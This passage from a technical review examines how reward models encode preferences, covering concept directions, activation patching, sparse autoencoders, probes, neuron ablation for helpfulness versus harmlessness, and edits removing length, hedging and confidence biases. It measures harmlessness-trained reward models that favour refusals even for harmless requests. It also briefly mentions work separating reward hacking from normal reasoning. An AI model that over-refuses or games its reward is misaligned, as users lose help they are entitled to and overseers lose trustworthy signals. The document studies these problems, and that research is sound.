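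Confidence and hedging both have positive cosines, which is more surprising because they are near opposites. If each direction captured only its own concept, a head that rewarded one should penalise the other. Nadaf also ran a small behavioural test whose results conflict with the table. In paired responses with the same content, Skywork scored the longer and the more confident versions lower, and it scored flattering agreement with a false claim far below an honest correction. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That may be right for agreement, but it doesn't explain the reversals for verbosity and confidence. The test used only two or three pairs per attribute, so the reversals may be noise. Alternatively, the examples used to define each concept may also have been better answers on average. If so, all six directions would share a component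 of general quality, like the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8) in the worked example above.

The same doubt applies to the angles between the directions for different dimensions of quality. Nadaf computed four such directions from the average difference between preferred and rejected responses. The cosines between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. Removing any one direction would clearly disturb the others. But each contains whatever preferred responses have in common, so the cosines may overstate how close the underlying attributes are. ArmoRM's concept directions had cosines of at most 0.08 with its averaged output vector. This could mean that the model depends less on any single concept, or only that the average poorly represents an output head that changes with the prompt.

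### Contribution and cause

Nadaf's main result is that a component that contributes a lot to the score isn't necessarily one the score depends on. To test dependence, Nadaf used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. The model rescores the chosen response with one component's output taken from the run on the rejected response, and the change in the score measures how much that component mattered. Nadaf did this for all 64 attention and MLP components, ranked them by the size of the effect, and compared this ranking with the ranking by contribution using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

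The average was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On a helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs contributed most (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, and patching the second changed it by 11.53. On a correctness pair, the largest effects came from attention in middle layers 9, 11 and 14.

Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, since parallel paths can make up for a missing late component, but nothing downstream can restore what an early one supplies. This can't be the whole explanation, because no layers follow the last MLP. Replacing its output at the last position with that of the rejected response should change the score by an amount comparable to the 5.60 points by which the two contributions differ. The copying procedure may be responsible. The library copies activations position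 by position, up to the end of the shorter response. When the chosen response is longer, its last position, the only one the head reads, keeps its original activation. Patching the last MLP would then have no effect on the score, however important that MLP was.

The large early effects also look suspicious. Helpfulness pairs in Skywork have an average score gap of 6.4, so making a chosen response look like a rejected one should take a change much smaller than 30. The first MLP's outputs are closely tied to individual words, and copying them from a different response probably gives the later layers an input that no real text would produce. Nadaf's library includes a version of patching that flags such abnormal activations, but the comparison used the plain version.

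The correlations also come from very little data, with one pair per dimension and three pairs for each model. They appear in a single-author preprint that describes the individual figures as point estimates. The three Skywork correlations were −0.445, −0.255 and −0.067, and two of the three for ArmoRM were slightly positive. This is too little evidence to conclude that contribution and importance are negatively related in reward models generally. It is much safer to conclude that they can differ, since that follows from the network's non-linearity without any experiment.

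The ranking by contribution is therefore a poor guide to where to edit, except in the last layer, where the effect of an edit on the score follows from the algebra regardless of the patching results. A large patching effect in an early layer isn't a good reason to edit there either. Almost any judgement depends on the first few layers, so a component there can have a very large effect on a helpfulness pair without being specific to helpfulness. In some layers in between, a preference may be distinct enough to remove while later layers don't yet rely on it for much else, but the only way to find those layers is to make the edit and measure its effect on other kinds of prompt.

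### Breaking activations into features

Concept directions have another weakness, which is that someone has to choose the concepts in advance. A sparse autoencoder avoids this. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + constant

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, and fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active. On any given text, fᵢ is zero for most features. People can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most. At the last layer of a reward model, feature i adds fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the score, so w · dᵢ is the amount it adds per unit of activation. Nadaf sets out this decomposition but leaves the experiment for future work.

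A less formal experiment examined earlier layers of an open reward model with about seven billion parameters. The model was built on GPT-J, an older language model, and trained on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The researchers trained autoencoders on six layers, with about 32,000 features each. They took the 2,000 response pairs with the largest score gaps, used gradients to estimate which 300 features mattered most, and set each of these features to zero in turn.

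Some of the model's preferences were crude. One feature was active on "I don't know", and removing that feature raised the score of one response from 4.79 to 6.02. The model penalized web addresses so heavily that answers with made-up ones scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris. An answer to a factual question scored higher if it contained the words "Thank you. No problem!" A response could also score much higher by telling the user that they were right and the assistant was wrong, which is the kind of preference a developer would want to edit.

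But removing the features seldom removed the preference. Zeroing three features for conceding a mistake lowered the score of responses that did so, but they still scored higher than a plain answer. Five features for different parts of a web address accounted for only some of the penalty. For repeated text, the researchers found a second feature, active on the punctuation after a repetition. Its direction had a cosine of 0.14 with that of the first, about nine times the typical overlap of random directions. Removing both features evened out most of the scores in one example, but a gap remained when the researchers tested more questions.

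Even with a dictionary of interpretable features, a developer may have to remove many of them to get rid of one preference, and each removal could disturb something else. It is unclear how far this applies to newer reward models. The GPT-J model separated chosen from rejected responses poorly, and the researchers looked only at extreme pairs and at short prompts they wrote themselves. The training data probably never included an assistant thanking itself, so the high score may reflect odd behaviour on unfamiliar text more than a learned preference.

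Later work applies the method to narrower questions. *SAFER* (2025) picks out features related to safety, and *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) looks for features that distinguish reward hacking from normal reasoning steps. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so one can trace each score to a few features.

### Probing for separate preferences

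A probe is a simple classifier trained on a frozen network's activations to find out what information they contain. *Probing Preference Representations* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark that applies probes to reward models. It fits a linear classifier to h, the vector that the reward model's head reads, for each of six attributes: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each classifier learns from roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and its accuracy on about 1,000 others is the reward model's score for that attribute. An easy version of the benchmark has two labels per attribute and a hard version has three.

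On the easy version, the best reward model with eight billion parameters averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the baseline it was trained from. This may not be a clean before-and-after comparison, because Wang and colleagues at one point describe their baselines as having had some preference training too. The largest difference was in harmlessness, where the reward model's accuracy was 90.9% and the baseline's was 80.4%. On the other five attributes, the reward model was ahead by only two to five points. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the information in a reward model comes from its backbone, and it suggests that preference training mostly changes how the score uses that information.

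Some of the other accuracies are hard to interpret. Five reward models with two to eight billion parameters, built on different backbones, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. That would happen if the classifier always predicted the more common label and 90.9% of the test set had that label. If so, the high accuracies are weak evidence that the activations contain information about complexity.

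No reward model ranked near the top on all six attributes. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations: the preference data emphasise some attributes and neglect others, and current training methods have trouble balancing several at once. The second would be a sign of entanglement, but the benchmark can't distinguish between the two. They also trained ten reward models on between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons and used each to train a policy with PPO. For every attribute, the correlation between the reward model's accuracy on the hard version and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. Since the reward models differed mainly in size and amount of training data, more data may have improved both accuracy and win rate.

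The probes can also be used without changing the reward model. Wang and colleagues computed the average activation for each label and measured each new response's distance from the nearest average. Discarding the most distant responses during PPO, on the theory that their scores were unreliable, raised the policy's win rate from about 57% to 62.5%. Discarding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

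Two limits of probing matter for editing. A probe may detect an attribute in h that has no effect on the score. Several of the six classifiers may also rely on the same direction, because each is trained separately. If correct answers are usually coherent, a probe for coherence can do well by detecting correctness. High accuracy on both would then suggest two separate preferences, even though the model had only one direction for them.

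### Scoring every possible word

Researchers can also study a reward model's preferences from its scores alone, by having it score far more responses than any benchmark contains. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, and had ten open reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as the answer. Models built on Gemma scored about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

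The models' preferences differed considerably, even between two models from the same developer. The two-billion-parameter model, based on Gemma, gave its highest score to "LOVE" and most of its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. The three-billion-parameter model, based on Llama, gave its highest score to "freedom" and most of its lowest scores to fragments of computer code. The two were 12 places apart on the same leaderboard, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to expect such different preferences.

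The researchers compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with rankings from a website where volunteers had made about 1.8 million comparisons. "Black people" ranked around 200th with the volunteers and, on average, around 6,600th with the models. The researchers suspect that training for harmlessness caused this. Words for minority groups appear disproportionately in offensive responses, which annotators reject, so the model may learn to score the words themselves lower. The researchers didn't test this explanation, and the volunteers were not a representative sample. If they are right, ordinary training produced the kind of off-target effect that editors of reward models worry about. An edit meant to reduce the penalty on these words could likewise weaken the model's penalty on abuse.

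The models also didn't treat "best" and "worst" as opposites. When the researchers changed the question to "the worst thing ever", many tokens that had scored badly scored badly again, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions. The score seems to combine how good the thing is with how suitable the word is as an answer. If an edit meant to change one of these changed both, the side effect would be easy to miss in tests that used only positively worded prompts.

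More frequent words also tended to score higher, which the researchers think may carry over from pretraining. Part of the effect came from positive words being more common. After they controlled for this, the effect remained clear in eight of the ten models for "worst", but in only five for "greatest" and two for "best".

### Preferences that come from the backbone

In their later work on inherited values, Christian and colleagues investigated where the difference between Gemma and Llama began. They used 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted into "agency" (individual achievement) and "communion" (relationships). They found the same difference in the probabilities that the language models assigned to these words before being turned into reward models. It appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

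To compare two language models directly, they turned around the formula for the ideal end point of RLHF. If a reward turns a starting model into a trained one, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities recovers that reward, up to scale and a constant. One can then take any two language models and ask what reward would turn the first into the second. In practice the raw ratio is largest for junk tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

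score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability Gemma assigns to a token and q is the probability Llama assigns to it. For the original question, "Freedom" scored highest in the whole vocabulary, a Markdown symbol scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. The models ranged from one to seventy billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with size.

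Training on preference pairs narrowed the gap, and the choice between two datasets made little difference. But one family of reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons. These models keep the original output matrix, and their training includes a penalty that preserves the backbone's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues think the penalty may also have preserved the inherited values, though they didn't isolate its effect. If they are right, a developer who protects a backbone's abilities during an edit may also preserve some of its unwanted preferences.

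### What a reading leaves open

None of these methods can show that a preference is separate enough to change alone. In Skywork, agreement and helpfulness have cosines of 0.340 and 0.290 with the reward direction. If their own directions are at right angles, removing agreement leaves the weight on helpfulness at 0.290. But if they have a cosine of 0.53 with each other, the lowest that Nadaf found among the four dimensions of quality, removing agreement lowers that weight to 0.290 − 0.340 × 0.53, or about 0.11. Their cosines with the reward direction are the same in both cases, and a probe could read both attributes equally well in either.

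Measuring the angle between the two directions would settle this calculation, but only for the directions as estimated. If the examples of agreement were also more helpful, the measured angle would be too small, and the developer would expect more damage than a cleaner edit would cause. The developer would also need to know whether helpful answers to other kinds of prompt lie along the same direction, and whether the score depends on agreement itself or on something that usually accompanies it. Existing responses can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same scores for them. Distinguishing between those explanations requires changing one thing inside the model while holding the rest fixed, and checking which judgements change.

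## Switching neurons off: helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model

Tanwar and Atanasova switched off some of the neurons in reward models trained to prefer helpful responses, harmless responses, or both, to see which judgements changed. The two preferences are a natural pair to test for entanglement because they sometimes conflict: a full answer to a dangerous question is helpful, while a refusal is harmless.

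### The data and the models

The training data are HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons that Bai, Jones and colleagues collected at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). For the helpful half, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help and picked the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, which training treats as the rejected one. As *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out, annotators judged each pair only by the standard of its half. A reward model trained on both halves therefore has to infer from the prompt which standard applies.

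Tanwar and Atanasova used six backbones, three sizes of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) and three of SmolLM2 (from 2025, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). From each they trained a helpful model, a harmless model and a mixed model, with three random seeds each, which makes 54 reward models. They tested them on tasks from RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Four of the two-choice tests, on which guessing gets 50%, show how different the three kinds of model are:

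| Average accuracy (%) | Harmless model | Helpful model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests it should refuse (XSTest) | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming (XSTest) | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval Easy) | 17.8 | 87.4 | 88.4 |
| Wrong answers that look helpful (LLMBar Neighbor) | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |

The harmless model seems to have learned to favour refusals more than to recognise harm. It prefers the refusal 99% of the time when refusing is right and 94% of the time when it is wrong. A model that preferred refusals equally often in both cases would average 50% over the first two rows. The harmless model averages 52%, the helpful model 51% and the mixed model 75%, so only the mixed model can usefully distinguish requests that should be refused from those that should be answered. We can check whether this competence survives when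 neurons are switched off.

### What the mixed model keeps

To measure how much mixed training costs, Tanwar and Atanasova define a retention score. Let A and B be the sets of test items that the helpful and harmless models get right, and M the set that the mixed model gets right. Then

retention = |M ∩ (A ∪ B)| / |A ∪ B|

or the share of items that at least one single-purpose model gets right and the mixed model also gets right. It averaged 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. Retention was high for simple behaviour, such as following ordinary instructions (96% on one AlpacaEval subset) and refusing offensive requests (87%). It was lowest on adversarial tests, where the wrong response looks helpful, at about 24% on three of the four adversarial LLMBar subsets or just above. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that joint training preserves coarse behaviour and degrades the more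 specialised kind.

The averages make the results look worse than they are. They combine two-choice tests, where a model that guessed would retain 50%, with four-choice tests, where it would retain 25%. The union in the denominator is also a demanding standard. When the two single-purpose models disagree on every item, their union covers the whole test, so a single set of rankings can match it only by being right on every item.

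The adversarial result also has a simpler explanation, which is that the harmless model generally prefers the response that looks less helpful. It gets only 18% on ordinary instructions but 74% on LLMBar Neighbor, because that preference is usually correct on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest, based on the 74%, that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to misleading responses. If the simpler explanation is right, the mixed model followed the helpful model's preferences on these tests, including its weakness for responses that look good, and didn't lose a skill.

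Held-out HH-RLHF pairs give clearer evidence that training on both kinds of data makes a reward model worse. The helpful and harmless models matched the annotators' choices on about 71% and 72% of pairs from their own halves, while the mixed models matched them on 67% of pairs from both. Even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly, their scores were closer to zero than those of the single-purpose models. The score gaps between responses are therefore probably smaller, which would weaken the signal for a policy trained on these scores.

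### Zeroing the most active neurons

A neuron here is one entry in the middle of an MLP, where the network has expanded its activation and applied a non-linear function. Tanwar and Atanasova gave neuron j in layer l an importance score equal to its average activation over one half of the data:

s = average of aⱼˡ(x) over prompts and responses x

The researchers took the top 10% as the neurons for that preference, most of which were in the late layers. They then set these neurons to zero during scoring and measured accuracy again.

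Switching the neurons off lowered the harmless model's accuracy by 12 to 13 points on harmlessness tasks and raised it by about a point on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful model, accuracy fell by 7 points on helpfulness tasks and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the gains as evidence that the neurons for one preference also suppress the other.

We can explain most of the gains without any suppression, because nearly all the accuracies moved towards the 50% expected from guessing. The harmless model fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on requests it should refuse and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on those it should answer. The helpful model rose from 0.2% to only 14.1% on refusing dangerous requests. If a model gets almost everything wrong, scrambling its scores can only raise its accuracy, so we can't tell from these results whether we are seeing a weaker preference for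 refusals or general damage. The harmless model's average over the two XSTest rows stayed at 52%, but that doesn't settle the question, because the model couldn't tell the two kinds of request apart even before the change.

The mixed model did have that ability, and zeroing its own top tenth of neurons lowered the average from 75% to 57%. This is good evidence that the intervention damaged an ability as well as a preference.

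There is little evidence about other capabilities. Switching neurons off in the helpful model reduced its accuracy from 72% to 50% on one mathematics test, which pairs answers written by people with incorrect answers from a language model. But with no neurons switched off, helpful models built on the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 scored 90% on this test, while those built on the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 50%. The test is probably measuring style, since the smallest model did best and the largest did no better than chance.

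The damage also varied widely between backbones. Among the harmless models, those built on SmolLM2-1.7B lost 24 points on harmlessness tasks, while those built on GPT-2 Large lost nothing. Tanwar and Atanasova treat the GPT-2 Large result as a peculiarity of that model. The result might also mean that the most active neurons aren't always the important ones.

### Zero or the mean?

Zero is an arbitrary value for a neuron. If a neuron's activation is around 3 on every text, setting it to zero removes no information about the text but gives later layers a value they never normally receive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) warns that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones above it in this way. The usual alternative is mean ablation, which sets the neuron to its average over a set of texts. According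 to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this removes what varies between texts and keeps what is constant. That suits a reward model, since only differences between responses affect its rankings.

The choice matters especially here because the researchers picked neurons with high average activations, and zeroing changes those neurons most. Tanwar and Atanasova compared their method with picking neurons at random and with picking those whose activations had changed most during preference training. Zeroing the most active neurons did the most damage, which they took as support for their method. But we would expect the same result if the neurons carried no information about either preference and later layers merely relied on them being active.

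Tanwar and Atanasova tried mean ablation but rejected it because the results varied too much between models. For the harmless models, average accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF pairs in five of the six backbones was 71.8% intact, 58.5% after zeroing, and 72.8% after mean ablation. Most of the damage in those five could therefore have come from using zero as the replacement value. In the sixth, mean ablation lowered accuracy to 22%. Among the helpful models, mean ablation did more damage than zeroing in four of the six backbones.

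Some of these numbers are questionable. Mean ablation reduced the mixed SmolLM2-360M model's agreement with annotators from 68.5% of pairs to 6.7%, but even reversing all its original rankings would have left 31.5% correct. Counting tied scores as errors could produce such a low figure, as could a software bug. The results also vary greatly between seeds. The mean-ablation results are too erratic to show that the chosen neurons are unimportant, but they show that the size of the effect depends on the replacement value.

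Mean ablation sometimes does significantly more damage than zeroing, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in image classifiers. To avoid guessing, researchers can use optimal ablation, described in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024). It fixes a component at whichever constant harms performance least, so any remaining damage can't be due to a badly chosen constant. At the least, researchers can repeat the main experiments with a second method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does for language models.

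### Neurons that both preferences use

If helpfulness and harmlessness used different neurons, a developer could edit one set and leave the other alone. Tanwar and Atanasova compared the top tenths of the helpful and harmless models by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either, and got about 50%. As a baseline they drew random neurons, keeping the number in each layer the same, and got 30%. (Without that restriction, two random tenths would overlap by only about 5%. The baseline is high because both sets crowd into the same late layers.)

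The overlap is clearly more than chance, but it may have little to do with the two preferences. All three kinds of model start from the same backbone, and a neuron that is very active on most English text will probably appear in both sets. Comparing both sets against the most active neurons in the untrained backbone, or against those for unrelated text, would show how much of the overlap comes from such neurons.

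The researchers then zeroed the shared neurons and the two unshared groups separately in the mixed model. Zeroing the shared neurons lowered performance by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. The respective reductions were 1.2 and 0.8 points for the harmless-only neurons, and 0.0 and 0.8 for the helpful-only neurons.

The groups may differ in size, which would make the comparison less fair. Tanwar and Atanasova put the shared neurons at under 5% of all neurons, but this doesn't fit their definition of overlap. If each set is 10% of the neurons and s% are in both, then s / (20 − s) = 0.5, which gives s = 6.7 and leaves only 3.3% in each unshared group. The shared neurons would be just under 5% if the overlap were nearly half of each set instead of half of the union, and the three groups would then be about equal. Shared neurons also passed the activity threshold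 in both models, so they are probably more active on average, and zeroing changes their values more. Still, having twice as many neurons would hardly explain an effect eight times as large.

The small averages for the unshared groups hide something useful. Here are the two XSTest rows again for the mixed model, with baselines about a point or two away from those in the earlier table:

| Neurons set to zero in the mixed model | Should refuse (%) | Should answer (%) | Average (%) |
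|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 62.3 | 74.8 |
| Shared | 61.8 | 56.5 | 59.2 |
| Harmless-only | 82.3 | 68.5 | 75.4 |
| Helpful-only | 86.5 | 60.7 | 73.6 |

Zeroing the shared neurons makes the model worse at both kinds of request. Zeroing the harmless-only neurons makes it favor refusing less and answering more, without reducing its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. On the other safety tests, accuracy likewise fell on all six that reward refusing at least in part, and rose on both that reward answering. This looks like a small, fairly contained edit to one preference, and it lowers performance on helpfulness tasks by less than a point. The effects are only 2 to 10 points and come from averages over small models, so they should be replicated before anyone relies on them. But they suggest that some of the preference for refusing can be changed separately, even in a model where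 the preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness overlap heavily.

### Common features or conflicting ones?

Shared neurons could hold features that both preferences depend on, such as whether a response answers the question, or the two kinds of training could have pushed them towards incompatible uses. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this with activation patching, copying the shared neurons' activations from the helpful model into the mixed model and recording whether accuracy on each task rose or fell. They then did the same with activations from the harmless model. They scored a task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had any effect.

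On harmlessness tasks, the average score was −0.500 for shared neurons and 0.375 for random ones. If nearly all patches had some effect, this means the two patches disagreed about 75% of the time for shared neurons and 31% of the time for random ones. On helpfulness tasks, the scores were −0.039 for shared neurons and 0.088 for random ones, both close to an even split between agreement and disagreement. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the shared neurons are sites of conflict. The harmlessness result gives this conclusion some support, but the helpfulness result gives it almost none.

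The scores also don't reflect the size of a change, so a shift of a tenth of a point counts as much as one of ten points. The eight harmlessness tasks are far from independent, since most of them depend on how highly a model rates refusals.

A negative score may not indicate interference. The helpful and harmless models make opposite choices on almost every pair that contains a refusal, so copying any influential set of neurons from each should pull the mixed model in opposite directions, because this brings over part of each model's preference. The test shows that these neurons carry much of the preference, but not that one preference prevents the mixed model from learning the other, as would happen if two features had to share a direction under superposition.

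Earlier work on ordinary language models found a similar pattern with a better method. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of about seven billion parameters before and after safety training. It selected the 20,000 neurons whose activations had changed most, about 3 to 6% of the total, and copied their activations from the safety-trained version of each model into the earlier version. This recovered over 90% of the effect of safety training and barely affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. Copying the activations of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Using real activations avoids setting neurons to an arbitrary zero, and the safety training only rescaled activations, so a given neuron should have had much the same role before and after. Tanwar and Atanasova retrained every weight, so it is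 less certain that a neuron in the helpful model corresponds to the same-numbered neuron in the harmless model.

Chen and colleagues also found that the neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped considerably but needed different activations. Giving the shared neurons the activations from helpfulness training made the models less safe, while the activations from safety training made them less helpful. The neurons for reasoning and other abilities were distinct from these. If the same is true of reward models, an edit to harmlessness would probably disturb helpfulness and would be much less likely to disturb the ability to check a proof.

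### The same mixture in larger models

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already studied this conflict in 2022, without looking at neurons. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 42,000 comparisons, and varied the split between helpfulness and harmlessness data in steps of 10%. Models trained on only one type of data scored far below chance on the other, as Tanwar and Atanasova's single-purpose models do on many refusal tests. Models trained on a mixture did well on both, and the exact proportions mattered less in larger models. When the researchers increased the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest.

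Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model in effect classifies the request, then scores the response by the standard that applies. The conflict may be milder in larger models because they are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, the conflict again arises because the head has to give an attribute the same weight for every prompt, and a better backbone can reduce it.

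The accuracies that Tanwar and Atanasova report on held-out HH-RLHF pairs partly fit this account. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's accuracy was 6.0 points below the average of the two single-purpose models at 135 million parameters, 4.0 points below at 360 million, and 1.0 point below at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 doesn't follow this trend, since its largest version had the largest gap, at 5.9 points. All these models are much smaller than the eight-billion-parameter reward models that researchers usually study. Bai and colleagues warned that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

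Large reward models still showed traces of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. In the 2022 experiments, models trained only on helpfulness data gave well-calibrated probabilities, while those trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident, with score gaps smaller than their accuracy justified. But when Bai and colleagues added comparisons of summaries to the mixture, large models did as well on dialogue and on summaries as models trained on either alone. Judging summaries is a separate skill that doesn't require the model to score refusals differently.

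## Editing a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues tested direction removal on the last-layer activations of five finished reward models. Three of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and differ mainly in their backbones. The other two are AllenAI-Llama-8B, from the makers of RewardBench 2, and DeBERTa, a much weaker model from 2023.

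### Directions from paired examples

The method needs pairs of responses that differ in one attribute. For hedging, both responses give the same answer to the same question, but one begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" and the other just states the answer. The direction is the difference between the averages for the two kinds of response, and a few hundred questions per dataset are enough to estimate it. For answer position in multiple-choice questions, the researchers estimate a direction for each of the positions A to D and remove all four.

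The researchers built the length pairs from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They had a small language model attempt each problem 100 times, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model with no preference about length should pick the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is the original or the expanded version.

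| Accuracy against an incorrect solution (%) | Concise, before | Concise, after | Expanded, before | Expanded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa has the usual preference for long answers. It can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, so its 84% score on expanded solutions came from length alone. The 37-point drop in that score after the edit is therefore not a loss of competence.

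The four newer models instead penalise length, sometimes enough to prefer a wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Removing the length direction recovers much of the lost accuracy in three of the models and a little in Skywork-Llama-8B, while accuracy on concise solutions changes by less than a point. This edit has the smallest side effects of any edit in the study, and the theory predicted the least damage in this setting.

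Training against a preference for length seems to have made the four models penalise padded mathematics more than length in general. The expansions came from a small model told to add context, so some may be worse answers, which a good reward model should score lower. On RewardBench 2, the same four models still score longer responses higher overall, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, although these figures pool different prompts, and some prompts may attract responses that are both longer and better. When a small model wrote 64 ordinary solutions to each GSM8K problem, the correlation between length and score within a problem was close to zero for all four.

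### Hedging, confidence and the strength of an edit

All five models penalised hedging. Adding the hedge to the correct answer, while leaving the wrong answer direct, lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction, no model's accuracy fell by more than 1.8 points, and two models did slightly better with the hedge.

The edit also made the preference for directness depend on whether the model could identify the correct answer. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the direct version of the correct answer to the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it ranked the answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time when it didn't. After the edit, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%. Apparently a large, nearly constant bonus for directness had been hiding a smaller preference that varied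 with the model's knowledge. By the researchers' own standard, a model that can identify the correct answer should always prefer the direct version, but the edited model failed to do so in about a third of such cases.

Stated confidence is harder to edit. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to a correct answer and recorded which version the reward model scored highest. They then measured the rank correlation between that choice and whether the model had answered the question correctly without the label. A well-calibrated model should prefer high confidence when it knows the answer and low confidence when it doesn't. The researchers removed the directions for the three levels at different strengths α, where 1 is complete removal:

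| Correlation between preferred confidence and correctness | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

DeBERTa's correlation stays below 0.04 throughout. Removing the directions completely doubles the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B and cuts it by almost two thirds in Skywork-Llama-8B. Fein and colleagues explain that the directions in a strongly biased model mostly capture an unwarranted preference for high confidence, while those in a better-calibrated model also carry information about whether the answer is correct.

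The collapse at 1.5 follows from the algebra. For a single direction p, the edited head's weight along p is (1 − α)(p · w), so α = 1.5 leaves half the original weight with its sign reversed. A model that rewarded high confidence would then reward low confidence. If it chose "low" for almost every answer, its choices would give no information about correctness, and neither would always choosing "high". The best strength lies between these extremes and varies by model, so a developer needs questions with known answers to find it.

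The right attribute to edit may also differ. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects edits separately for each reward model and dataset, without using preference labels.

When Fein and colleagues removed Skywork-Llama-8B's confidence directions, apparently at full strength, its calibration got worse but its RewardBench 2 score stayed at 89.4%. The benchmark's responses rarely come with a confidence label, so a model can lose calibration without ranking any of them differently.

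### What counts as "no worse"

Removing the length, position and hedging directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. (The paper is inconsistent about whether this combined edit also removed the confidence directions.) AllenAI-Llama-8B dropped the most, from 79.8% to 77.9%, while Skywork-Qwen-8B stayed at 85.4%.

Fein and colleagues describe the edited models as statistically non-inferior to the originals. This means they found evidence that any loss of accuracy was smaller than a chosen margin, whereas an ordinary significance test is used to find evidence of a change. They set the margin at 5 percentage points because the scores of the top five models on the leaderboard spanned about 5 points, and those of the top ten about 8. An edit could therefore take the best model down to around fifth place and still pass. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which gets 10.6%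 of the benchmark wrong, a 5-point loss would increase errors by almost half.

The measured losses are much smaller than the margin, and they are better evidence of safety than the test result. AllenAI-Llama-8B might well have failed the test with a margin of 1 or 2 points. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also reports RewardBench 2 accuracy for each subset after its edits, which would reveal a larger loss in a single domain.

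Some edits were also harmless because they did very little. Removing the position directions from Skywork-Llama-8B left accuracy at 89.4% but hardly affected the position bias. On multiple-choice GSM8K questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions went from 7.6 to 7.7 points. In DeBERTa, where the bias was much larger, the same edit reduced the standard deviation from 27.7 to 4.3 points.

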